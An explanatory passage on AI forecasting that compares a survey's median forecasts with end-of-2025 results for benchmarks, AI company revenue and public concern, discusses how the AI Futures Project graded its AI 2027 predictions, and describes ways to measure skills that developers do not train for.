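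Registering predictions in advance prevents people from remembering only the striking cases. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
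| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good, unlike the superforecasters' earlier forecasts for MATH and the IMO. But revenue was almost twice what respondents had forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they had forecast. Predicting benchmark scores well evidently did not make people good at predicting AI's effects. Most respondents followed the survey's organisers on social media or read their newsletters, and half expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030, so other groups might have made different mistakes.

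A published forecast helps only if its authors later grade all of it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By mid-2026, the project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. It had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the two figures cover different sets of predictions.

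Forecasters can also test skills that nobody trains for. This is hard because developers rarely disclose what they train on, and they soon start training for popular tests. One solution is to use a test once and then replace it, as Kirgis and colleagues did by giving agents the questions behind unpublished papers. Another is to have experts judge a small random sample of the work that a program has scored. If the experts' ratings rise along with the automatic score, the skill is probably improving. If only the automatic score rises, models may just be getting better at passing that test.
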